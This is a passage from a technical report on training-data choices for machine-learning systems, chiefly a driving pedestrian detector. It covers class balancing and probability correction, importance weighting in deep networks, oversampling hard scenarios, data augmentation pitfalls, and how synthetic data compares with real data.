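At a threshold of 0.5, balancing raised the share of cancers the models caught from about 30% to around 70%, but lowering the unbalanced model's threshold to 0.192 had a similar effect. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also ran simulations in which only 1% of patients had the disease, and balancing pushed the intercept to −4.5 or below.

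*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested three balancing methods on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients. The models included neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, which are more flexible than logistic regression. None of the methods improved the ranking of patients overall, and all of them tended to make the predicted probabilities worse.

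These results are strong evidence against balancing classes by default, but weaker evidence against collecting more night-rain images. Clinical models mostly start from measurements that someone has already chosen, such as age or blood glucose, whereas a detector must learn from pixels what a wet, badly lit person looks like, and new images can help it learn this.

### When the correction fails

The prior correction assumes that each class contains the same mix of examples in training as in use. Suppose the developer balances the regions by adding pedestrians from night rain, so that half of all the training pedestrians come from night rain but only 1% of the background does. Within night rain, pedestrian regions now outnumber background regions 50 to 1, so the network learns to associate darkness and rain with pedestrians. If the true ratio there is 1 to 49, the correct factor for a night-rain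 region is 1/(50 × 49), or 1/2,450. A score of 0.90 then means a probability of 0.4%, but the standard correction gives 15.5%.

One remedy is to split the classes into subclasses and correct the frequency of each. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* does this without knowing the subclasses in advance. The method still assumes that only the subclass frequencies have changed, so it can't handle pedestrians who look different from any in the training data.

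The correction also requires the model's probabilities to be accurate for the training data, which memorization can prevent. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, adjusting the intercept corrected the average prediction, but models trained on repeated or artificial cases still tended to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and others in which standard recalibration could not fully correct the distorted probabilities.

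Sometimes no prior correction is needed. If the developer raises the share of night rain to 20% but leaves the proportion of pedestrians within it unchanged, this is covariate shift, and the correct probability for each region stays the same. Applying the correction here would introduce an error.

In practice it is safer to check the probabilities on a sample of matched data and refit them there. *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay* did so for a model that predicts which stroke patients will reach hospital late. At a second hospital, the average squared error of the model's probabilities was 0.180 after training with SMOTE and 0.122 without it. Refitting the SMOTE model's probabilities on that hospital's data reduced the error to 0.123, about the same as training without SMOTE. Before refitting, the SMOTE model had also understated the risk of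 late arrival, as one would expect if late arrival was the more common outcome, because balancing makes a common outcome look rarer.

### Importance weights in large networks

Importance weighting is the classical way to keep the extra night-rain images and still train for the operational profile. It multiplies each example's error by a weight, which is how often its kind occurs in use divided by how often it occurs in the data set. If night rain is 1% of use and 20% of the data, its images get a weight of 0.05 and all others a weight of about 1.24. The weighted average error then estimates the average error in use.

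Shimodaira explained in 2000 when such weights matter. A straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. Given enough data, a model flexible enough to be right everywhere reaches the same answer with or without weights.

Large neural networks can usually fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each, with weights from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights had a large effect at first, but after 1,000 passes through the training data, the share of test images that the networks called dogs no longer clearly depended on the weights. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label, about the same as the 78% among networks that differed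 only in their random starting values.

This happens because a network that already classifies every example correctly can keep reducing cross-entropy, the standard training error, by making its outputs larger. The error on an example shrinks roughly exponentially as the output grows, so a weight of 256 is equivalent to shifting the output by only about 5.5. That shift moves the boundary between cats and dogs a long way when outputs are small, but it hardly matters when they are very large, and the boundary then depends only on where the nearest examples lie. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

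This also applies to weights that favour rare cases, and the same theory covers repeated examples. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples still changed the network's behaviour. Penalizing large parameters did too, but the strength of the penalty then determines how much the weights matter. Short training also preserves the weights' effect. When they adapted a language model to recognize paraphrases, the influence of the more extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, but developers usually stop after three or four.

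Later work offers several ways to make importance weights effective. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, 2021) attributes their lack of effect to the cross-entropy loss rather than the size of the network. Replacing cross-entropy with a loss that shrinks more slowly restored the effect of the weights and improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy.

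In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the early phase of training, using 100 images of each of two handwritten digits and 10 of each of two others. With ordinary training, the network separated the common digits from each other by step 40 but did not begin to separate the rare ones until step 183. With re-weighting, it was learning all the distinctions by step 70. In the simplified network they analysed mathematically, both kinds of training eventually reach the same result, so the benefit depends on stopping before then.

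Another option is to train the whole network normally and then retrain only its last layer, which has too few parameters to fit every example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, found that weights work again in this setting but have to be larger than usual. For two classes with bell-shaped data and a squared error, they derive the weight on the rare class that equalizes the two error rates:

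r + (r − 1)·δ / (2π − δ),

where π is the rare class's share, r is the ratio of common to rare examples, and δ is the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of retraining examples. With 512 inputs and 25,600 image regions, 2% of them pedestrians, the weight is 97 instead of the usual 49. With fewer than 12,800 regions, no weight equalizes the errors. Experiments on real photographs showed the same trend, with smaller retraining sets needing larger weights. In their theory, weighting also beats deleting common examples, because deletion leaves so little data.

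### Training a planner on difficult scenarios

Bronstein and colleagues used their difficulty scores to choose training data for a planner that learns by imitating recorded driving. They sorted more than 5 million ten-second segments, totaling over 14,000 hours of driving, into ten equal groups by difficulty. They trained each version of the planner ten times and tested it in simulation on 20,000 segments sampled in proportion to ordinary driving. In the results below, "failure" means a collision, leaving the road or leaving the planned route, and "progress" means the distance covered relative to the recorded driver.

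| Training data | Collisions | All failures | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random 10% | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest 10% | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest 10% | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Hardest 1% | 1.39% | 3.66% | 79.4% |
| 10% of segments, mostly hard from the start | 1.17% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
| 10% of segments, hard ones added gradually | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

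In the "mostly hard" version, the hardest tenth supplied about 57% of the training examples. In the gradual version, that share rose from 10% to about 35%. The gradual version had the fewest failures in this comparison and about 15% fewer collisions than the planner trained on everything. The test matched ordinary driving, so the deliberate mismatch improved average performance, not only performance on rare cases.

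Further runs tested importance weights, with the training program choosing hard segments according to the planner's current errors. With strong prioritization and no weights, the collision rate was 1.06%. Weights that half corrected for the oversampling raised it to 1.47%, and full weights raised it to 1.99%, worse than random sampling. Weights evidently did matter for this planner, which imitates continuous movements and trains for a fixed number of steps. A developer who oversamples dangerous cases and then fully corrects for it during training may lose the benefit.

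The study covers one kind of planner, and in the main tests the other road users repeated their recorded movements. More recent work often generates the rare scenes instead of finding them. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) reports 46.5% fewer collisions for one planner trained this way, but the gains in simulated driving varied between planners.

### Signs of too much oversampling

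False alarms are usually the earliest sign that oversampling has inflated a model's scores. When trained on balanced classes and used with a threshold of 0.5, the pedestrian detector raises alarms at true probabilities as low as 2%, where 49 alarms in 50 are false. The problem is worse for rarer events. If a collision predictor trains on two uneventful clips for every dangerous one, but only 0.03% of the clips it processes in use are dangerous, the prior correction turns a score of 0.90 into a probability of about 0.5%. Mined clips also differ from ordinary driving in other ways, so the true probability could be higher or lower, but reading the score as 90% would be a mistake.

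False alarms can make a car brake needlessly. Bronstein and colleagues did not measure braking or comfort, but their figures for progress offer some indirect evidence. The planner trained on the hardest 10% covered 78.0% of the recorded driver's distance, about three points less than the one trained on a random sample. In a test on busier roads, where simulated drivers could react to the car, the "mostly hard" planner had fewer collisions than the random-sample planner but made much less progress (75.5% against 84.6%). Excessive caution would explain this, although the researchers left the cause open.

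Oversampling can also harm performance in ordinary conditions. On the easier segments, the planners trained mostly or entirely on hard ones did no better than the random-sample planner and sometimes did worse, particularly at staying on the road and following the route. Adding the easiest tenth of segments to the hardest tenth lowered the failure rate from 3.10% to 2.94%, although this also doubled the training data. To check for this harm in the pedestrian detector, the developer can run each new version on the same dry daytime drives and count false alarms and unnecessary braking per hour as the share of night rain in the training data goes up.

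## Augmenting data with transformed examples

A team can mirror, crop or darken each copy of its thousand night-rain images instead of repeating them unchanged. Engineers call this data augmentation. Ashmore and colleagues describe it as an option when new examples are unavailable, or too expensive, slow or dangerous to collect. Augmentation also makes memorization harder, because the network rarely trains on the same pixels twice.

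Augmenting data with a transformation T assumes that T leaves the right answer unchanged. If f*(x) is the right answer for an image x, this means that f*(T(x)) = f*(x). A transformation that satisfies this condition is called label-preserving. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) prove that if T changes the right answer but the training data keep the old label, a model flexible enough to fit every training example learns the wrong answer, and further training on the same data cannot correct it.

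*Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (2017) observes that many augmentations used in practice break this rule, and proposes a weaker one. A transformation may make an image unrecognizable, but should rarely turn one class into another. The weaker rule helps the pedestrian detector little, because one of its classes is "background". If a developer darkens an image until the person disappears and keeps the label, the detector learns to report pedestrians on empty streets.

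### Geometric changes

Whether a geometric change preserves the label depends on the task and the size of the change. A handwritten 6 turned by ten degrees is still a 6, but a half-turn makes it a 9. For pictures of house numbers, *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) dropped rotation for this reason. It also dropped sideways shifts, because an 8 pushed half out of the frame looks like a 3. *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* (2020) kept shifts for handwritten digits but limited them to two pixels to avoid cutting off any part of the digit.

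In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) added randomly flipped road signs to their training data, and recognition accuracy fell by 6.78%. They attributed the drop mainly to asymmetrical signs. Mirroring a left-turn sign, for example, turns it into a right-turn sign.

Some transformations change the right answer in a known way, so the developer can change the label to match. *CeyMo* (2021), a data set of road markings, had few left arrows, so its developers mirrored images of right arrows to get more. They left out images with bus-lane, cycle-lane and "slow" markings, which lose their meaning when mirrored. To train a car to steer from video, *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) mirrored frames from the centre camera and reversed the steering angle.

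Even a valid transformation can hurt performance. *Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations* (2019) found that requiring a network to give the same answer for every rotation of a photograph made training harder and lowered accuracy. A model that detects people on streets gains little from learning to recognize them upside down.

### Colour, weather and erasing

Changing an image's colours doesn't work when the correct label depends on colour, as it does for a traffic light. Brightness changes are a problem when they hide the object, and the safe range is narrower for images that are already dark. Halving the brightness of a photograph taken at noon leaves a pedestrian visible, but the same change can hide someone in a dark coat at night.

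Adding artificial rain to an image usually preserves its label, since the streaks don't change whether it shows a person. But it may do little to prepare a detector for real rain, which also puts drops on the lens and reflections on the road. Temel and colleagues added 3,080 copies of sign images with artificial rain, snow, blur and other effects to 7,292 unaltered images. Average accuracy under such effects fell by 0.45%, which they attribute to the copies coming from signs already in the training set.

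*TigAug* (2025) reports a much better result for traffic-light detectors. The detectors' mean average precision, a standard score for finding and classifying objects, fell by 39.8% on transformed test images. Retraining on transformed images then raised it by 67.5%. If both figures are relative changes, retraining brought the detectors back to roughly their original score. The gain was measured on images altered by the same tool, so it doesn't show how well the detectors work in real bad weather.

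Erasing covers part of an image, usually with a rectangle, so that the network cannot rely on a single feature. The label stays correct if enough of the object is still visible. A 64-pixel square over a parked car is harmless, but the same square can hide all of a distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall.

### Mixed examples and adversarial perturbations

Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportion:

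x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂,

where λ is between 0 and 1. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label by area. Here the claim is that the right answer changes in step with the pixels. It fails if the pasted rectangle contains only the pavement beside a pedestrian, because the label then credits the new image with part of a person who isn't there.

Mixup and CutMix can still raise accuracy. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) compiles results for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's accuracy was 76.1% without either method, 77.7% with mixup and 78.4% with CutMix.

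An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to increase the model's error as much as possible. Developers limit the change to each pixel and assume that a person would still give the same answer. A common limit is 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. Such a change is barely visible in daylight, but if a dark coat is only six steps brighter than the wet road behind it, a perturbation within that limit can erase the coat. Balestriero and colleagues also cite work showing that robustness to such perturbations can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, even with unlimited data.

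### Images that no camera will record

Some transformations fill gaps in the training data within the ODD. A slightly darker image of dusk, or one with more vibration blur, could have come from the car's own camera. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report that EASA commissioned, distinguishes changes to pixels, domain, objects, scenes and whole scenarios, and notes that these levels may be linked to the ODD. A developer can sort altered images by these levels and check each one against the ODD's limits.

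Augmentation can produce images that no camera would record, such as a blend of two streets or a pedestrian whose head is covered by a grey square. Mirrored photographs are also unrealistic, though less obviously. *Visual Chirality* (2020) found that text, watches, shirt collars and traces of the camera's image processing can reveal that a photo has been flipped.

Impossible images can still help because the network learns from the relation between image and label, which can still be correct. If a grey square hides the head, the network has to use the legs and outline, which will also help when an umbrella hides the head.

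Making training examples less realistic is worthwhile only up to a point. *WeMix* (2020) analyses label-preserving augmentation and measures how far it shifts the distribution of inputs. When the shift exceeds a threshold proportional to log(n)/n, where n is the number of examples, training on the original data is better in theory. This threshold is about 60 times lower with 100,000 examples than with 1,000, so a distortion that helps a small data set may harm a large one. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) describes one remedy, which is to train on altered and unaltered images together and finish on unaltered ones.

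### How random cropping changes the size of objects

Touvron and colleagues found that random cropping, one of the most common augmentations, makes objects look larger in training than in testing. During training, the usual program cuts out a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph and resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels. During testing, it resizes the photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels and takes the central 224 × 224. The training rectangle covers 54% of the photograph on average, according to *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020), while the test square covers about 77% of a square photograph. Because the smaller training crop is resized to the same width as the test crop, the objects in it look larger.

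If the crop keeps a fraction σ² of the area, it magnifies objects by 1/σ compared with using the whole photograph. The ratio of an object's size in testing to its size in training is therefore

σ × 256/224.

The average of σ is about 0.71, so an object's size in testing is on average about 0.8 times its size in training. A pedestrian who moves from 40 to 50 metres away from a camera shrinks in the image by the same ratio. In the most extreme crops, the object is about three times as large in training as in testing.

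The simplest remedy is to use larger test images. Dividing 224 by 0.8 gives 280 pixels, and of the sizes Touvron and colleagues tried, 288 worked best, raising ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.0% to 78.4% without retraining. At 448 pixels, accuracy fell to 76.6% because the network's last layers received averages over many more image positions than in training. Briefly retraining the final classifier and the normalization layer before it, using test-style crops, corrected this, and accuracy reached 79.0% with 384-pixel images.

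The same correction also reduces the compute needed for training. A network trained on 128-pixel images and adjusted for 224-pixel images reached 77.1% accuracy, slightly better than one trained at 224 pixels throughout. A follow-up, *FixEfficientNet* (Touvron et al., 2020), applied the method to a newer family of networks. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise follow a standard recipe of training on 176-pixel images and testing on 224-pixel ones.

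These figures come from classifying whole photographs, so they don't apply directly to a detector that processes complete camera frames. The developer can check for the same problem by comparing pedestrians' pixel heights after augmentation with those in recordings from normal use.

### Better on average, worse for some classes

Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with increasingly strong random cropping, averaging 20 runs at each strength. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. When they reused the networks to identify species in another data set, stronger cropping also lowered accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%.

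Each class was tested separately for evidence that cropping had failed to help. At 99% confidence, 2.6% of classes showed such evidence with ResNet-50, but chance alone would account for at most about 1%. Two newer kinds of network had rates of 0.7% and zero, so the severity of the problem depends on the network. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters and doesn't alter the images, also harmed some classes.

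They explain this by arguing that classes tolerate cropping differently. Using six trained networks, they found that some classes remained recognizable with only 8% of the image, while others began to lose information at around 50%. They found the same pattern with erasing and colour changes. But when they stopped cropping the harmed classes and kept cropping the rest, the harmed classes did not recover.

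Kirichenko and colleagues offer a better explanation. A close crop of a car may contain only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to classify wheels as cars. The developer has to crop "car" images less to avoid these misleading examples, since cropping "wheel" images less doesn't remove them.

They also found that ImageNet's labels exaggerate the harm, because each photograph has only one label even if several are correct. For the 50 most affected classes, strong cropping lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points with the original labels, but by only 1 point when any correct label counted. Some of the harm was still real, since about 10% of the confusions they examined were between unrelated things, such as bath towels and pillows.

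Their remedy is to crop images less if they belong to classes that the network wrongly predicts more often as cropping gets stronger. For each class, they chose the cropping strength that gave the fewest false positives and false negatives combined.

| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class (crops down to 8%) | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
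| Mild for every class (crops down to 60%) | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for harmed classes, strong for the rest | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder for 50 over-predicted classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The last policy recovers nearly half of the accuracy that the harmed classes would gain from mild cropping, while lowering the overall average by only 0.1 points. A detector with separate classes for cyclists and pedestrians could have the same problem. A crop of a cyclist's head and shoulders looks like a pedestrian, so if the detector starts labeling pedestrians as cyclists, the developer should reduce the cropping of cyclists.

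*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the concern to mixed images. In *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024) argue that augmentation is only part of the cause of differences in accuracy between classes, because large differences exist without it. On four of their five data sets, random cropping widened the range of class accuracies by one percentage point or less. On ImageNet, it narrowed the range by three points. This doesn't contradict the earlier findings, because individual classes can still lose accuracy when the range narrows. Their remedy gives weak classes more weight after each pass through the data. On ImageNet, it raised average accuracy in the worst tenth of classes only slightly, from 35.9% to 36.7%.

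In *When Generative Augmentation Hurts*, Gupta and Brown (2026) cut eight of 37 cat and dog breeds to 20 or 50 training photographs each, then added 500 flipped, rotated, recoloured or blurred copies per breed. The accuracy gap between common and rare breeds grew from 12.8 to 14.8 points, although with only three runs this could be chance. Gupta and Brown suggest that 20 photographs provide too little variety, however many copies are made. The copies also gave each rare breed more than three times as many training images as each common breed, so excessive oversampling may have contributed. The standard training already included random crops, flips and colour changes, so the copies had less to add.

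### A checklist for augmentation

The developer should first list every transformation, including those that a software library applies by default, with its range and how often it is applied. For the pedestrian detector, part of the list might look like this:

| Transformation | Range | Could the camera record it? | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | Half of all images | No | Labels that depend on left or right |
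| Darkening | 50–100% of original brightness | Usually | People remain visible at night |
| Cropping | 50–100% of the area | Sometimes | Enough of each person remains, at a realistic size |
| Erasing | One square, up to 64 pixels wide | No | The square never covers a whole person |

Next, someone who knows the task should check the labels, ideally by marking the pedestrians in unlabeled transformed images and then comparing the marks with the labels carried over from the originals. If 300 randomly chosen images contain no errors, the true error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Night rain needs its own sample, and so do the strongest settings, where errors are most likely.

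The developer then removes one transformation at a time and retrains the model, keeping everything else fixed. Testing eight transformations takes 27 training runs if the developer does three runs without each transformation and three with all of them. At 36 hours per run, the average for *TigAug*, this would occupy one machine for about 40 days. A quicker first step, which Kirichenko and colleagues recommend, is to train one model with milder augmentation and compare the two models' errors. Removing transformations one at a time can also mislead, because two that have the same effect may each appear useless while the other remains. Training a model without either tests whether both can be discarded.

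Finally, the developer should report false positives and false negatives for each class and condition group, because overall scores hide where the errors fall. *An approach based on class activation maps* (2025) tested seven augmentations, all of which improved on training without any, but could conclude little about their effects from overall scores. It therefore also examined maps of the image regions that influence the network's answer. A simpler method is to count which individual answers change. In *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation* (2020), adding rotated digits corrected 57 of 10,000 test answers and spoiled 18, a net gain of only 0.39 percentage points. A developer would need to know whether the spoiled answers had something in common. In a driving system, for example, they might all involve pedestrians in night rain.

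The report should also give the number of original images separately from the number of copies. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a data set of 1,267,558 images, but this total includes augmented ones. An image and all its copies have to stay together, in either the training data or the test data.

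## Synthetic data in place of real examples

Synthetic data comes from a computer program instead of a sensor. It can add pedestrians whom nobody has filmed, whereas altered copies of a thousand night-rain images still show the same pedestrians on the same streets. Each synthetic example also comes with a label, but the label's reliability depends on how the program works.

### Where the examples and labels come from

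In a driving simulator such as the open-source CARLA, the developer places three-dimensional models of people, cars and buildings in a virtual street and sets the light and weather. Graphics software then calculates what a camera there would record. Since the simulator stores every pedestrian's position, it can label each image exactly.

The simulated image is less reliable. Liu and David (2026) note in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* that simulators often ignore changes in light, sensor delays and noise, and that simulated data tend to be cleaner than real data. Exact labels can also cause the same problem as darkening an image too far, because the software labels a person even when their pixels match the dark wall behind them, unless the developer sets a minimum visibility.

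A generative model learns from real images or videos to produce new ones. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The system turns the street map from a recorded drive, with a box around each road user, into realistic video. A language model rewrites the description of the drive so that the same street appears in rain, in fog or at night.

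The map and boxes serve as labels, which are correct only if the video matches them. If the generator omits a pedestrian in a dark corner, the pedestrian's box marks empty pavement. Ren and colleagues filtered the videos with a multimodal language model, which discarded 3%. Its instructions list visual faults such as vanishing objects and distorted shapes, but don't include comparing the video with the boxes.

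Engineers can also generate training data with a physical model they already trust, using its calculated results as labels. Computational fluid dynamics, for example, calculates how air flows around a car from the laws of conservation and motion. Each calculation is slow, so engineers train a network to predict the results, using calculations for many body shapes as training data. In another case that Liu and David cite, researchers simulated more than 20,000 configurations of an evaporation system and trained models on them.

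Here synthetic data can be matched data, because the network's job is to reproduce the calculation. Any error in the calculation carries over, though. The network's error relative to the real world is at most

|network − calculation| + |calculation − world|.

If calculated drag is within 3% of wind-tunnel measurements and a network trained on the calculated values is within 2% of them, the network is within about 5% of the measurements. Engineers can check the 2% figure by running more calculations, but they need measurements to check the 3% figure, which holds only for the kinds of shape that have been measured.

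### How synthetic data mislead a model

A network uses whatever predicts the label in its training data, including flaws that the generator leaves. Suppose a developer uses a generator to paint pedestrians into 20,000 real images of empty streets. If the painted areas have a faint repeating texture, that texture predicts "pedestrian" better than a human outline does, but real cameras don't produce it. Painting litter bins and bare pavement with the same software removes this particular shortcut. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) warns that when models learn such artefacts, adding data may stop improving their accuracy.

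Removing generator artefacts from synthetic images would solve only part of the problem. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) describes adding these artefacts to real photographs at increasing strengths. Any amount made the trained models less accurate at telling aircraft types apart. But real photographs with heavy artefacts still produced much better models than fully synthetic images did, because they kept details such as the correct arrangement of engines.

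Missing variety is harder to notice, because each picture may look right on its own. A generator might show nearly all pedestrians from the side and in mid-stride. It may also produce images that don match what the people who labelled the real data meant by a word. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) gives the example of "whiskey jug", which in the ImageNet collection means a clay jar with a distinctive label.

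Generators also pass on the biases of their training data. If people in rainy photographs nearly always carry umbrellas, people in the generated rain scenes will too, and adding more of these images strengthens the bias.

Some generated scenes are unlikely or impossible. One of the sample descriptions from Ren and colleagues has palm trees dusted with snow. An image of this odd scene can still be useful if the labels are right, as can an image with a grey square over someone's head. A pedestrian whose feet hover above the road is worse, because the detector may learn a wrong relation between a person's position in the image and their size.

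### Testing synthetic data against real data

The most direct test of synthetic data is to train one model on it and another on real data, then try both on real images. *Evaluating Synthetic Data's Effectiveness* (2025), a white paper from the defence company Thales, reports this test for a small network that must find a target among clutter in acoustic images. Thales made the synthetic images with 3D software, then made them more realistic with a generative network. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed targets more than false alarms. The network trained only on synthetic images scored 0.98 on new synthetic images and 0.17 on real ones, while a network trained on real images scored 0.74 on real ones.

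The score of 0.17 may exaggerate the problem, because it depends on an alarm threshold and the validation images for the synthetic-only network were all synthetic. On a measure that needs no threshold, that network did better on real images than the real-only network (0.72 against 0.52). Much of the failure may therefore come from the threshold, which a few real images could correct. But Thales had only 28 real images of the target for training, validation and testing together, so chance could explain much of either result.

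A second test is to train a classifier to tell real images from synthetic ones. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports an experiment with 10,400 real photographs of big cats and bears. A multimodal language model described each photograph, and several image generators turned the descriptions into new pictures. The classifier separated real from generated pictures with very high confidence, even when the pictures came from the best generators, although people find it difficult to tell them apart.

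If a classifier can perfectly separate synthetic images from real ones, no image could belong to both sets, so high accuracy on one set doesn't guarantee high accuracy on the other. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a model on correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled real ones. The model performed poorly on real images, but a developer who compared models using only synthetic images would not have discovered this.

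Importance weights can't correct for the difference between synthetic and real images when a classifier can easily tell them apart. With equal numbers of real and synthetic images, the weight of an image is c/(1 − c), where c is the classifier's probability that the image is real. If c is 0.1% for nearly every synthetic image, each gets a weight of about 0.001 and contributes almost nothing. The synthetic images may still be useful for training, but the developer has to show this by testing the trained model on real images.

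Comparing image statistics can help explain the difference. Thales found that the average spatial frequency was lower in its synthetic images than in its real ones, which suggests they had too little fine detail and noise. The synthetic images were also more uniform in texture, perhaps because they repeated patterns or contained too little clutter.

Thales then plotted the internal representations of a network trained on both real and synthetic images. The training images formed four groups: real targets, real clutter, synthetic targets and synthetic clutter. On new images, the network still separated synthetic targets from synthetic clutter, but it could not do the same for real ones. It had in effect learned a separate rule for each source.

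General quality scores for synthetic data are less dependable. Fidelity scores measure how realistic the synthetic examples are, and diversity scores measure how much of the variety in real data those examples cover. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) adds an authenticity score, the share of examples that the generator did not copy from its training data.

In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity scores with 14 checks on artificial data with known flaws. In one check, the synthetic data covered only one of the ten clusters in the real data. In another, one set of points lay on a sphere and the other on a separate ring around it, so the real and synthetic data did not overlap. Every score failed many of the checks, and some failed to measure even the basic property they were designed for. A good score is therefore weak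 evidence that a synthetic data set is realistic or varied.

### Adding synthetic images or replacing real ones

An experiment on mixing ratios can keep the total number of examples fixed, so that each synthetic example replaces a real one. *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data* (2025) uses 11 sets with the same size and class balance, ranging from all real to all synthetic in steps of ten percentage points. This design measures how useful a synthetic image is compared with a real one. A developer who already has real images would normally keep them all and needs to know whether adding synthetic ones helps, which this design does not test.

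The share of synthetic examples used in training can also differ from their share of the dataset. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) draws half of the training examples from real images and half from a generated pool ten times as large. This keeps the generated images from crowding out the real ones, but each real image appears ten times as often as each generated one, which brings back the risk of memorization.

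Adding synthetic images to a training set can make a detector less accurate. In *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), a detector trained on 86 real photographs had a mean average precision of 0.691. Adding 25% synthetic images lowered it to 0.633 on average over four runs, with an uncertainty interval for the drop of 0.020 to 0.114. Replacing real photographs with synthetic images lowered the score much further, to 0.370 when half were replaced and 0.220 when three quarters were, each in a single run.

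*The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) reports that a pallet detector improved when trained on a mix of real and synthetic images, although up to 500 synthetic images alone could not replace 160 real ones. The gain was most notable when only a tenth of the real images were used, and it extended to test images unlike the training data.

The best ratio evidently depends on the kind of synthetic data. For training language models, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that it was about 30% for one kind of rephrased web text, but often below 5% for synthetic textbooks when the models and data sets were small. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) gives a theoretical estimate of the best ratio, which could at least narrow the range a developer has to try.

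*Physical AI* (2026), a survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites a study in which fewer than 1,600 simulated examples were as useful as 200 real ones on four robot tasks. At eight to one, it would take 28,000 synthetic images to replace the 3,500 extra night-rain images that the pedestrian detector needs to reach a 4.5% share. However, the study's simulated and real set-ups were closely aligned, and the survey warns against expecting the same rate elsewhere.

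### The robot study behind the sevenfold gain

*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal et al., 2025) found that simulated data can improve a robot's success rate two- to sevenfold when real data are scarce. The robot arm had to push a T-shaped block to a target position, guided by two cameras. People steered the arm to record 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations, and a planning program produced 500 or 2,000 simulated ones. The team trained the control network on various mixtures of the two and tested each version 20 times on the real robot.

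With 10 real demonstrations, the best mixture of real and simulated data raised the number of successes in 20 attempts from 2 to 14. With 50, it raised the number from 10 to 19. With 150, the network succeeded every time without simulated data, and adding some led to a slight decline within the margin of error. The improvement with 10 demonstrations is too large to put down to chance, but the factor of seven is imprecise, since 2 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

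To find out how far the gain would go, Wei and colleagues replaced the real robot with a second simulator that had different physics and lighting. This allowed 200 attempts per version and up to 4,000 demonstrations from the first simulator. Success rose and then levelled off, and raising the ceiling took more demonstrations from the target environment. The average squared error in the predicted movements was roughly proportional to

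S^(−0.285) · T^(−0.587),

where S is the number of demonstrations from the first simulator and T the number from the target environment. Doubling T cuts this error by a third, and doubling S cuts it by 18%. It therefore takes about four times as many simulated demonstrations to match the effect of doubling the target data.

A further analysis suggests why the gain levels off. For each movement of the real robot, the team looked for the most similar training examples. Most were real, even though the network had trained on ten times as many simulated demonstrations. The simulated demonstrations mattered mainly in situations the real ones did not cover, so adding more helps little once they have filled those gaps.

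Making the simulated images look exactly like the target environment slightly lowered success. The two environments had different physics and so required different movements, and the network needed some visible sign of which one it was in. Telling it the source of each example restored its performance. When the physics matched, removing the visual difference helped. A simple classifier could also perfectly distinguish real from simulated scenes using the robot networks' internal representations, so simulated data can be useful even when a classifier can tell it from real data.

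Keeping synthetic images visibly different from real ones is less useful for a pedestrian detector, because an image of a person should get the same label whatever its source. An exception would be when a simulator labels people whom human annotators could not see.

### Generated driving scenes

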